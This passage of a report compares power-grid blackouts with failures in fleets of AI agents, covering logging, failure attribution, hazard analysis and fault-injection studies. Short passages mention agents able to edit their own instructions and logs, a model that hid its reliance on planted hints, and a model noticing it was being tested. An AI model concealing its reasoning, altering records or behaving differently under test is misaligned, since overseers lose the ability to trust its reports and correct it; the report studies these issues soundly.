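Most of these experiments used programming, office or chat tasks. Two smart-home studies, one by Marghalani and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues, come closer to physical control, but both used simulated homes. Darius and colleagues worked out their grid scenarios on paper. Thapa and colleagues also give a hypothetical example, in which an attacker corrupts the documents that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it.

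Records from real use are also scarce. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they had not yet seen one deliberately connect different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Many customer-facing agents had narrow jobs, and often only one agent was active at a time. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a classification of communication failures and recommends testing it on deployed agents.

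The findings on messages probably carry over best, because an agent that runs a pump could lose a warning in a handover just as a coding agent does. The failure rates probably do not carry over, because programmers can discard a bad change and try again, while an agent that opens a breaker immediately changes the voltage for everyone else. Programming benchmarks also leave out physical links between agents, and such links caused most of the failures on the power grid.

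### Does known engineering still apply?

One side of the dispute regards agents as a distributed system (many computers that work together by exchanging messages) and expects familiar methods to work. The failures often look familiar. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents with agents in real use, including runaway loops and unlimited retries, both of which cloud engineers have dealt with for years.

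Several proposals follow from this view. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats coordination as a part of the system that engineers design separately, and draws on older work on distributed systems. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) seeks reliability through redundant agents and consensus, which works only to the extent that the agents' errors are independent. Xing and Lin also recommend redundancy, along with checkpoints at which the system tests one part's output before another part uses it. They acknowledge that these measures require extra computing and energy, and suggest matching the number of checks to the risk.

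The opposing view is that many engineering methods assume fixed behaviour, which adaptive agents do not have. According to Thapa and colleagues, the security of critical infrastructure has long depended on bounded behaviour and human-speed decisions. Reid and colleagues add that a conventional risk assessment lists everything a new system will do, which is impossible for a general-purpose agent. Agents also adapt to one another, so test results may be out of date after a few months. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* notes that a designer cannot tell from the architecture alone which of Cemri and colleagues' 14 types of failure is most likely.

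*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports a search of 600 of Cemri and colleagues' records for a classic fault in which programs interfere with each other through shared data, much as AWS's Enactors did in October 2025. The search found no cases, which puts the rate in such records below about 0.6%. The paper explains that the records follow conversations and tasks, while the fault arises in shared data. The result therefore does not show that agents are free of the fault, but it does show that a tool for classic faults can find nothing in records full of other failures, so known engineering covers only part of the problem.

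Considering the methods separately resolves much of the disagreement. The retry limit for an overloaded server, L < C / w, holds for any client, whatever its reasons for retrying, provided that something outside the client caps the number of attempts. A simulation of a cascade depends on predicting how each device will respond, so it loses much of its value when the devices are agents. The adaptive-agents objection is therefore much stronger against methods that predict individual reactions than against methods that limit what any participant can do.

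The published risk frameworks do more to describe the problem than to resolve the dispute. Hammond and colleagues (2025) sort failures between advanced agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Darius and colleagues generalise many of these risks and focus on those that could harm a large part of society. Reid and colleagues instead distinguish between agents governed by one organisation, by several under shared rules, or by no common authority. The second case resembles the power grid, where data centres and grid operators follow common rules but cannot see each other's settings. They also take a middle position in the dispute. They would extend some practices from human organisations to agents, such as separating duties and keeping audit trails. They consider other problems new, including failures that spread faster than people can intervene and a flaw shared by every copy of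 an agent.

Agents may also be able to notice and repair failures that no relay could, an advantage that both sides tend to understate. A relay near Granada could not have worked out that its trip would raise the voltage for others. Reid and colleagues report that the Australian telecommunications company Telstra has tested agents that detect an unplanned outage and move important network programs to working hardware. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. It resolved the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation.

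But an agent that notices a failure does not always repair it. Ash correctly diagnosed Flux's confusion and did nothing about it. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which agents planned, carried out and criticised a task, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier agents' errors. A repair can also do damage if the agent sees only part of the network. In Spain, trained operators calmed the swings with measures that raised the voltage. Several agents making repairs at once could work against each other in the same way, with less time for anyone to notice.

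## Finding out what happened after a network failure

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and the operators whose grid failed first did not know that it was failing. The investigation is still a good guide to what people need to record before a network fails to be able to understand the failure afterwards.

### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

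The blackout began on the grid of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. Its control-room software sounded an alarm whenever an important piece of equipment changed state or passed a limit. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up until the program's memory overflowed. The rest of the software kept collecting correct readings and sending them to neighbouring grid operators. FirstEnergy's operators could have checked any line by opening the right screen, but they had no reason to look, because having no alarms normally meant that nothing had changed.

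The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the next two hours.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:27 | A 345-kilovolt line trips and reconnects. A neighbouring utility phones about it five minutes later, and FirstEnergy's operator dismisses the call |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and its programs move to a backup server |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too. Computer staff receive an automatic page but do not tell the control room |
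| 15:05 | A second line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and its checks pass, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | A third line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | The line that tripped at 14:27 disconnects for good |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:06 | The loss of a fourth line starts the uncontrolled cascade, which is nearly over by 16:13 |

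The backup server did not help because the alarm program moved to it in its stalled state. The restart at 15:08 failed for a similar reason. The checks confirmed that every program was running, but nobody asked the control room whether it was receiving alarms. According to NERC's final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, more than 90 minutes passed before the operators suspected a problem, although on a typical day they would have received scores of routine alarms in that time. Periodic tests of the alarm program would have exposed the fault much earlier, but FirstEnergy had none.

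A second organisation, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), should have noticed. It coordinated grids across the region and had software that estimated the state of the whole network every five minutes. That day an analyst switched off the automatic schedule to fix a data problem, forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. Later the software failed again because it listed a line in southern Ohio as in service when it was out. MISO received signals that breakers had opened on FirstEnergy's grid, but its software did not link those breakers to the lines they served.

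All three lines that touched trees were still within their emergency ratings. The first to disconnect for good was carrying only 44% of its rated load. The task force concluded that the only way to avert the blackout might have been to disconnect customers using at least 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, and that by 15:46 it may already have been too late.

### Putting the records in order

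Investigators had thousands of time-stamped records of breakers opening, generators stopping and voltages changing, but some of the time stamps were wrong. The U.S./Canada Power Outage Task Force's *August 14, 2003 Outage Sequence of Events* (2003) explains that some computers had fallen behind and stamped events late, and that some clocks had not been set to the national time standard. The investigators first identified the events whose times they could trust, then used them to correct the others.

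Suppose recorders at two substations register the same sharp voltage dip, one at 15:32:03 and the other at 15:32:11. The dip reaches both almost at once, so the second clock is eight seconds ahead of the first. If the second recorder then shows a line trip at 15:32:20, the trip happened at 15:32:12 by the first clock. This correction works for a clock that is wrong by a constant amount, but poorly for an overloaded computer, whose delay changes from one minute to the next.

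Most of the cascade took place within a few minutes, so a difference of a few seconds in a recorded time can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. The first timeline, from September 2003, puts the loss of the fourth line at 16:06:03, while NERC's report of July 2004 puts it at 16:05:57. The timeline also attributes the loss of the southern Ohio line, which later led to errors in MISO's software, to a brush fire, while the final report attributes it to a tree.

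Investigators needed more than records to determine what had happened to FirstEnergy's lines. Relay data for the line lost at 15:05 showed the typical pattern of a short circuit through a tree and gave its location, where a field team found the remains of a tree with burn marks. A tree-trimming crew had seen another line touch a tree at 15:32.

To test possible causes, engineers next built a model of the eastern grid with more than 43,000 nodes and adjusted it until it matched measurements at over 1,500 places, which took thousands of hours. They then removed components one at a time. Just before 15:05, the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible losses, but not after the first line had failed. The engineers also restored a power plant, Eastlake 5, which had shut down at 13:31. With the plant running, no line in the model exceeded its emergency limit, so the shutdown had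 mattered even though it did not start the blackout.

NERC counted something as a cause only if the blackout could not have happened without it, and required the causes together to be enough to produce the blackout. It also looked for the decisions behind the alarm processor's failure, such as running the control room without any check on the alarms, rather than counting the failure itself as a cause. A definition like this suits network failures well because it allows several causes without requiring a main one.

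### Recorders, clocks and phase angles

The task force recommended recorders with satellite-synchronised clocks at every kind of facility whose data a future investigation might need. Such recorders already existed, but too few sites had them. Grid engineers use three main types of recorder. The rates in the table come from NERC's *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources*, a standard for larger solar, wind and battery plants.

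| Recorder | What it stores | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-of-events recorder | Breakers opening and closing, inverter fault codes and alarms | At each event |
| Fault recorder | Voltage, current and power around a disturbance | 64 samples per cycle, or 3,840 a second, for at least two seconds |
| Dynamic disturbance recorder | Voltage, current, power and frequency | 60 times a second, continuously |

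Most of these devices must keep time to within a millisecond, but individual inverters are allowed to be off by up to 100. If one inverter's clock is 100 milliseconds fast and another's is 100 slow, two trips less than 200 milliseconds apart can be recorded in the wrong order. These clocks are accurate enough to put events in order for much of a cascade like Spain's, but not for its last seconds.

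The standard also requires owners to be able to retrieve data for 20 days, provide it within 15 days of a request, and repair a broken recorder within 90 days or submit a plan to do so. Inverters already operating before the standard took effect must store fault codes only if they can. Owners have until 2030 to install the equipment, according to PolicyRisk's *FERC Updates Rules to Keep Solar and Wind from Grid Glitches*.

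A phasor measurement unit (PMU) adds something that ordinary meters cannot show. Voltage rises and falls in a wave, and a PMU measures both the height of the wave and its phase angle, which is how far through the cycle the wave is at a given instant. The difference in angle between two places matters because it drives power from one to the other. For a simple line, the power is roughly

P = V₁V₂ sin δ / X

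where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, δ is the difference in angle and X is the line's reactance. If one of two identical parallel lines disconnects, X doubles. To carry the same power at the same voltages, an angle of 15 degrees has to grow to about 31. A widening angle therefore reveals that a path has weakened, even to someone who has no information about which line has gone.

The measurement depends on precise clocks. At 60 cycles a second, a clock error of one millisecond shifts the angle by 21.6 degrees, which would make it useless, while an error of one microsecond shifts it by about 0.02 degrees. NASPI's *Synchrophasor Technology Fact Sheet*, from the industry group that promotes the technology, lists an accuracy of one microsecond and a typical rate of 30 to 60 measurements a second. SCADA systems often report only every four to six seconds. North America had 200 networked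 research units in 2009 and almost 1,700 production units by 2014, most of them installed with the help of federal grants.

NASPI also reports that analysts believe PMUs could have prevented the 2003 blackout. PMUs would probably have helped MISO, whose software was not working. The claim is less convincing for FirstEnergy, because its operators had correct readings on their own screens and received several phone calls about their lines, but did not act on either.

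### Who investigates

A company that investigates its own failure has the best access to the records, but also the strongest reason to interpret them in its own favour. In Europe, grid operators classify incidents on a common scale, and the law requires an expert panel for the two most serious levels. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the panel that investigated the Iberian blackout. It had 49 members from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators, and experts from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators led it because the blackout had not affected their grids. Staff from the Spanish and Portuguese operators were also members, so the panel was not fully independent, but the records would have been hard to interpret without people who knew those grids.

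The panel published the sequence of events in October 2025 and only then turned to causes. The 2003 investigators also released a timeline first and warned that it did not explain the blackout. This order makes an early theory less likely to determine which facts investigators look for. According to the panel's briefing, its report does not assign liability and leaves that to national authorities (ENTSO-E).

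A promise not to assign blame should in principle make owners more willing to share data, but it reassures an owner less if they expect the national regulator to read the same report. The grid operators of Portugal and France delivered their data on time, while collecting data from other companies in Spain was harder, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). A presentation published by ESIG attributes delays to several Spanish distribution companies and power producers.

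### What the Iberian records lacked

The panel analysed more than 300 gigabytes of data, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*, but some of the data it needed did not exist, including fault recordings from several plants that had tripped. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that some data was not synchronised accurately enough to establish the exact order of events, and that its list of trips may be incomplete. Investigators in Ohio had the same problem 22 years earlier.

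The largest gap in the data was on small inverters. pv magazine reports that the panel learned about rooftop systems partly because two inverter makers shared combined figures they were not required to provide. The trade publication Digital Substation adds that there were too few phasor measurement units (PMUs) to reconstruct in full the swings in the minutes before the collapse.

Short limits on data storage can also leave investigators little time to request records. ENTSO-E set up the panel on 12 May, two weeks after the blackout. If Spanish owners had kept data for only the 20 days that the American standard requires, the panel would have had less than a week to ask for it. The panel has recommended standard rules for collecting data after future incidents.

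### Why a device's own log may show only success

Even a perfect log from a single device may contain no sign of a network failure. The log shows whether the device responded to its measurements as its settings required. The entries below illustrate what such logs would contain.

| Device | Entry in its log | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Relay near Granada, 2025 | Voltage above limit, transformer disconnected | The trip raised the voltage for other plants |
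| Data-centre counter in Virginia, 2024 | Third dip within a minute, site on backup power | Many other sites did the same at that moment |
| FirstEnergy's server, 2003 | Restart complete, all programs running | No alarm had come out since 14:14 |

An engineer checking any one of these logs would find no errors. Combining logs from many devices shows that the devices acted together, but not why. If plant A trips a second before plant B, the first trip may have caused the second, or both plants may have responded to the same voltage. To tell which happened, the engineer has to estimate what B would have done if A had stayed connected. This is why the 2003 investigators needed a model as well as a timeline.

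### What a record of agents would hold

Most of these records have a counterpart for AI agents.

| On a power grid | For a fleet of agents |
|---|---|
| Breaker movements and relay trips | Every command, and the equipment's measured response |
| Voltage and current | Sensor readings, documents and search results that the agent received |
| Relay settings | Model version, instructions, memory and text-generation settings at that moment |
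| Signals between control centres | The full text of each message, with a label for the message or event that prompted it |
| Satellite-synchronised clock | The same clock for the agents and the equipment they control |

The record should include the measured response because an agent's sending a command doesn't prove that anything happened. FirstEnergy's staff, for example, assumed the alarm system was working because its restart had completed. The third row is harder to fill in for agents than for the grid. A relay's settings may stay the same for years, but an agent's memory can change at every step, so the record needs a copy of that memory from the time of each important action.

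Labels that link messages can partly replace accurate clocks. A reply cannot come before the message it answers, so investigators can put a conversation in order even if the clocks are seconds apart. But once agents operate breakers or vehicles, investigators have to match the agents' records with the equipment's, so the agents' clocks need to be as accurate as the equipment's. Agents can also affect one another without any message, through a shared file, a street or a voltage. A record that contains only conversations would miss these links.

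The record should also be stored where the agents cannot change it. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could edit their own instructions, and an agent with similar access to its log could delete evidence by accident while tidying up files.

### Finding the agent and the step

Researchers have begun to measure how well language models can read such records, a task they call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it as finding the earliest step whose error ultimately made the system fail. A method gets one score for naming the right agent and another for naming the exact step, which is harder. For example, if an agent speaks at steps 2, 5 and 8 and makes the decisive error at step 5, a method that answers step 8 has the right agent but the wrong step.

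The first widely used benchmark was Who&When, published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with the decisive step. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that the runs came from two systems of agents based on GPT-4o. In the original study, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the decisive step.

*DeFA* (October 2026) gives newer figures for a standard method in which a model reads the transcript one step at a time. With three models, the method named the right agent in 41–47% of runs and the exact step in 22–27%. These are baseline results that specialised methods try to beat. In about 60% of runs, the step it named was within three steps of the right one. Checking only that step and the three on either side could save an investigator a lot of reading in a 100-step transcript, but those seven steps would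 be most of a ten-step one.

The labels in Who&When come from people who read the transcripts afterwards, and they may be wrong about which error was decisive. *ReCast* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, that avoids this problem. Each of its 12,326 runs, drawn from 15 agent frameworks, originally succeeded and then failed after a single error was inserted, so the cause of the failure is known.

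However, an inserted error has a single cause, and many network failures don't. The Iberian panel found no single root cause, and in pairs of coding agents, each half of the work often passed its own tests while the combination failed. A method that must always name one agent and one step will do so even in these cases, which may lead an operator to retrain an agent that did nothing wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is more suitable because it allows several steps to contribute to a failure and also scores the explanation and the proposed correction. Another model does the scoring, though, so the scores depend partly on that model's judgement.

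These tests mostly involve text, and their figures may not hold for agents that control equipment. For now, automated attribution looks useful for deciding which part of a long record a person should read first, but it is much too unreliable to assign responsibility.

### Replay and stated reasons

Investigators of a grid failure can rerun their simulation with one change, as they did with Eastlake 5. The same inputs give the same result, so any difference comes from the change. But an AI agent may choose differently on a second run even with nothing changed, and the supplier may have replaced the agent's model since the incident.

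Small variations add up over a long run. If an agent would repeat each of its recorded choices 90% of the time, it would repeat all 20 choices in a run only about 12% of the time. A single replay can also mislead. Suppose a group of agents fails in 30% of runs, and an engineer corrects one instruction and sees the next run succeed. That success is very weak evidence that the correction worked, because the uncorrected group would have succeeded 70% of the time. The engineer has to compare failure rates over many runs with and without the correction.

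The engineer can make this more manageable by giving one agent exactly the messages and readings it received in the incident and repeating only its next decision, perhaps 100 times. If the agent opens the valve in 95 of those runs, its inputs and design explain the decision well, but if it does so in only three, chance played a large part. The method works only if the record contains every input and the same model is still available. It does not show what the other agents would have done after a different decision, because their recorded messages were replies to the original decision.

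An agent's explanation of why it acted is less reliable than a relay's log, which records the measurement and the setting that together caused the trip. The model generates a plausible account from the information in front of it, and that account may not match the computation that led to the action. If the information is wrong, the explanation will be wrong as well. Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence, but it can also be incomplete. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often relied on hints that researchers had placed in test questions, but mentioned them only about a quarter of the time. Investigators can still use a stated reason as a lead and test it, for instance by removing it from the inputs and checking whether the decision changes.

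### Reporting duties for robotaxis and AI agents

An investigation can begin only if somebody outside the company learns of the failure. In 2021 the US road safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but an order of this kind does not cover most of what went wrong in San Francisco in December 2025, when vehicles made long stops. The number of long stops became public because a state regulator asked for it. In Wuhan, the operator and the authorities held the records, and neither had published a cause months later.

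Reporting duties for AI agents depend on the type of system and the harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, including a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death. The law applies to the model's developer, which may know little about how a water company uses the model. An overload that hurt nobody would usually not have to be reported under the law.

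The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering network failures, because it requires reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems, including some that help run electricity, water and road traffic. But a disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible", so a blackout that ends the next morning may not qualify. The reporting deadline also depends on when the provider establishes a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If a failure results from many agents from several companies each acting sensibly, every provider could honestly conclude that its own system was not the cause.

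Europe's grid operators classify an incident by its effect on the grid, so a blackout requires an investigation even if nobody has found a faulty device. A rule for fleets could likewise require an investigation when, for example, more than a set number of cars in one district stop for over two minutes.

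## Looking for network failures before they happen

A planner has to find failures before they happen, without the actual failure that an investigator would start from, and there are more combinations of faults than anyone can test.

### The N-1 rule

Suppose three identical lines bring power into a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts. If the city draws 180 megawatts, each line carries 60. Losing one line would leave 90 on each of the others, so the grid passes the N-1 test. If the city draws 240 megawatts, losing one line would leave 120 on each of the others, which is more than they can carry, so the operator has to reduce the flow beforehand.

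*(N-1) Criterion*, a glossary entry on the European rules, explains that the remaining equipment must handle the loss without exceeding its security limits. If the grid no longer meets the criterion after a loss, the operator must make it meet the criterion again as soon as reasonably practicable. At 180 megawatts, the operator would have to do this after one line fails, because a second failure would put the entire load on the last line.

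Now suppose a technician has mistakenly set the relays on all three lines to trip at 85 megawatts. Nothing happens while each line carries 60. The grid still passes the test on paper, because the planner compares the 90 megawatts each line would carry after one failed with its rating of 100. But when one line does fail, the relays disconnect the other two. A storm that brings down two lines on the same towers would also black out the city, even with the correct settings.

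Planners can test combinations of losses, but a grid with 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million groups of three. European operators therefore classify possible losses as ordinary, exceptional or out-of-range, partly by probability, and concentrate on those that seem credible. A shared setting is easy to leave off such a list because it isn't a component.

The Iberian grid passed the N-1 test on the day of its blackout. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that the regional coordination centre had found no N-1 violations during operational planning. A generator in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before, and another unit replaced it overnight. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that Red Eléctrica assessed the grid's security that morning and concluded that it did not need to replace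 the generator for the rest of the day.

Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) attributes the blackout to a series of circumstances that "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". The company has an interest in this conclusion, and it acknowledges that its calculations assumed every plant would meet its obligations. Several plants did not, and Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the trips violated the applicable requirements.

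The loss of the transformer near Granada was a single failure of 355 megawatts, the kind of event an N-1 test covers. The grid collapsed because of how other plants responded as the voltage rose. Red Eléctrica's description is accurate only if each later trip counts as a separate failure. An engineer who knew the plants' actual settings might have recognised some of those trips as consequences of the same rise in voltage.

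EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) puts more weight on the operator's planning. This review has interested sponsors too, the large power companies Iberdrola and Endesa. It notes that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for that day was the lowest recorded in 2025, and that operators made more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Software that rechecks a grid's security typically runs every five or ten minutes, so operators who switch equipment faster than that may be relying on results for a grid that has since changed.

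### Simulating the seconds after a fault

A basic N-1 check calculates where flows and voltages settle after the grid loses one component, and dynamic simulation also calculates how they get there. The program starts from a snapshot of the grid, applies a fault and advances in steps of a few milliseconds. At each step it calculates the voltages and flows, works out how every generator and control responds, and checks whether conditions have been past any relay's limit for long enough to trip it. If so, it disconnects the equipment that relay protects and continues.

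One wrong relay setting can change the outcome of a simulation. Suppose the voltage at a plant stays above its relay's limit for 0.3 seconds. If the relay has a delay of 0.5 seconds, the plant stays connected. If the modeller leaves out the delay, the simulated plant disconnects, which raises the voltage for its neighbours and may start a cascade that would not happen in reality. Modelling a delay that the relay doesn't have is more dangerous, because it can hide a real cascade.

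The 2024 loss in Virginia shows how much detail a model needs. A model that treated a data centre as ordinary demand would show it returning to full consumption after every voltage dip, and so would a model that included the backup batteries but not the dip counter. Even with the counter, a simulation that ended after ten seconds would miss the loss, because the third dip came after 15.9 seconds.

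In its May 2026 alert, NERC therefore asked planners to collect much more data from large computing sites, including the settings of the backup systems, the voltages and delays at which a site disconnects and reconnects, and the maximum rate at which its consumption can change. It also asked them to model the computers separately from the cooling equipment and, at minimum, to use a model called PERC1 for the computers. PERC1 represents electronics that stop drawing power during a disturbance and later resume.

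NERC also wants planners to know what a site is for, such as training AI models or mining cryptocurrency, and to consider new studies if its use changes significantly. Before a site goes into service, the grid company should check the model against the site as built, because a contractor may have changed the settings after the design stage.

### Hazard analysis by control loops

Engineers can gain confidence in a device by proving properties of its software, and AI has greatly reduced the work this takes. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude had written computer-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Earlier, verifying the core of a single operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. But these proofs cover individual components, and proving that every counter in Virginia worked as specified would not have stopped the sites from leaving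 the grid together. Model checkers for smart homes do examine rules together, but only the rules and physical effects that someone has entered.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that starts from the interactions between components. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can occur even if no component breaks. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then diagram every controller, human or machine, with the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe and what could cause that.

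For example, a robotaxi might stop at a dark traffic signal and request confirmation from a remote assistant. The command is "go", and the losses to prevent are injuries and delays to emergency vehicles. STPA considers four ways a command can be unsafe.

| Unsafe command | Consequence at the junction | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant does not give it | The car keeps blocking an ambulance | The request got lost |
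| The assistant gives it when the way is not clear | The car drives towards a pedestrian | The camera image does not show the pedestrian |
| It arrives at the wrong time | A clear junction has filled up by the time the car moves | The assistant has a long queue |
| It applies for too long | The car also crosses the next junction without asking | The software does not limit permission to one junction |

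This diagram has one car and one assistant, so it can show why one answer was late but not why a thousand were. In a diagram of the whole fleet, many cars share the same assistants, and a manager can add staff, change how often cars send requests, or stop sending cars into the area. The analysts would then check whether the manager learns of a surge in requests early enough to act and has a command that reduces them. Waymo added both capabilities after the December 2025 blackout.

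The right diagram is easy to find after a failure. STPA also gives no probabilities, so analysts would still need a queue calculation to find out whether an answer might take ten seconds or ten minutes. Still, the method should transfer well to AI agents because analysts can identify an unsafe command without predicting how often an agent will give it. The diagram is harder to keep up to date if agents can create their own connections, as happened with the two agents that messaged each other for nine days.

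### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, and he identified these systems by two properties. Their interactions are complex, meaning that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. They are also tightly coupled, so one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact too.

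Perrow also argued that unexpected interactions call for staff on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for central control and drilled responses. An organisation that needs both has to compromise on each. Perrow concluded that the risks of nuclear power and nuclear weapons outweighed any reasonable benefit and that society should give them up.

The Iberian blackout seems to fit this argument. Measures that calmed the swings also raised the voltage, and the loss of synchronism began only 22 seconds after the Granada trip. But Perrow's own chart of industries lists power grids as tightly coupled systems with mostly straightforward interactions. The theory is hard to test if experts can reclassify a system after it fails.

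Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including air traffic control and the crews of aircraft carriers. They found that these "high-reliability organisations" can change how they make decisions, which is a direct answer to Perrow's dilemma. A carrier's crew follows a strict hierarchy in routine work, but when the pace rises, authority moves to the people with the most relevant knowledge. Even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop flight operations.

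It is incomplete, though. Researchers who select organisations for their good records cannot easily show that particular practices produced those records. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found many dangerous incidents behind the apparently excellent record of US nuclear weapons. An aircraft carrier can also pause launches while its crew deals with a problem, whereas a power grid has to balance supply and demand continuously.

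Leveson and colleagues criticised both schools in 2009. They argued against Perrow that designers can change how complex and tightly coupled a system is. Air traffic control, for example, keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller usually has time to correct a mistake. They also told the Berkeley researchers that reliability is different from safety, since reliable parts can interact dangerously.

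Leveson's position seems the strongest, because design changes can loosen coupling. Germany made the same equipment on the same grid less tightly coupled by giving its older solar inverters different cut-off frequencies. Perrow's pessimism is still useful as a warning about incentives, because tight coupling often saves money. A company that runs a thousand agents on one model with one small support team has chosen tight coupling. It can choose a looser design, but it will have to pay for the slack.

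### Simulated fleets and shared events

A grid planner running a dynamic simulation has to build a model of each data centre, but the operator of a fleet of AI agents can run copies of the real agents in a simulated city or factory. The surroundings are harder to reproduce. If a simulation of San Francisco's blackout assumed that every confirmation request was answered immediately, no queue would form. The simulation therefore has to include support staff, depots and phone networks as well as streets.

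Cost is another limit, since 300 runs with 1,000 agents making 100 decisions each add up to 30 million decisions. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it was probably being tested. And if the agents belong to several companies, each company has to share its agents or supply models of them, which is the same problem NERC has with data centres.

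The most important test is to expose all the agents to the same event at once. Suppose 100 agents each manage the power supply of one site, and each disconnects its site in 10% of trials when tested alone. If the agents decide independently, a shared event will disconnect about ten sites and almost never more than 20. If they all react to the same detail of the event, about nine events in ten will disconnect no sites and the rest will disconnect all 100. Tests on single agents can't distinguish these cases because both produce the same 10% rate.

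Adding agents to the test does not solve this, because each run still provides only one observation of how the group behaves. If a mass disconnection happens in 10% of events, the operator needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it happens in 1%, the operator needs about 300, as in tests of a single agent. The runs also have to vary in timing, wording and severity, because the next real event will not exactly match any of them.

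### Injecting faults into groups of agents

Researchers have so far published more about another kind of test, fault injection, in which they deliberately cause an error and observe how it spreads. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault into three systems of agents, each run on GPT-5 and on DeepSeek-V3, both now old models. MetaGPT writes programs, with each agent passing its work to the next. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge can send an answer back for correction. Camel shops on a simulated website.

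They measured robustness by taking the tasks a system completed without the fault and calculating the share it still completed with the fault. These are some of their results.

| Injected fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that agents cannot carry out | 44–56% | More than 89% |
| An agent with an ambiguous role | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| An instruction to trust other agents blindly | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |
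| Repeated, circular or misdirected messages | More than 93% | Not tested |

Table-Critic did better on most of these faults, probably because its judge could catch errors. The systems worked on different tasks, though, so the comparison is imperfect. MetaGPT handled message faults well because its software discards duplicate and irrelevant messages before they reach the agents.

In the blind-trust experiment, Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to accept every answer without checking, then inserted errors into the answers. GPT-5 followed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and so caught the errors. A less obedient model is not necessarily safer, because it may also ignore correct instructions.

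Some low scores are also weak evidence about the agents. To test for vague instructions, the researchers replaced requests such as "Sort by revenue descending" with "Organize the data appropriately", and no agent can reliably infer the missing details. Their example of contradictory instructions, a 10% discount on orders over $100 with a maximum discount of $5, is unusual but not contradictory, because a program can satisfy it by taking $5 off every such order.

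Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied communication faults in *When Messages Go Wrong*, running more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks. They lost, delayed or altered messages at three points: requests for action, the observations that came back, and evidence passed to an agent that checks or decides. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. This percentage does not estimate how often agents fail, because the researchers caused the faults on purpose.

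Their more useful finding is that 20.7% of failures with complete detection records gave no immediate sign of trouble. When only part of a message arrived, the figure was 76.2%, because what arrived still looked like a valid message.

The layout of the group mattered more than the model. With faults present, agents in a flat layout completed 53.0% of tasks, while those in sequential and hierarchical layouts completed just over 3%. Switching to the flat layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed cases, while switching the model rescued at most 4.5%. Nearly all of the flat layout's advantage came in cases where the evidence was faulty, because the deciding agent often had another way to obtain it. The agents did not recover when the same fault reached every path to the evidence.

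Methods for injecting faults are developing quickly. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes altering correct messages wherever one agent delegates to another, because an error can gain authority each time an agent relays it. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into messages, model calls and tool calls, though engineers still have to compare the normal and faulty runs themselves.

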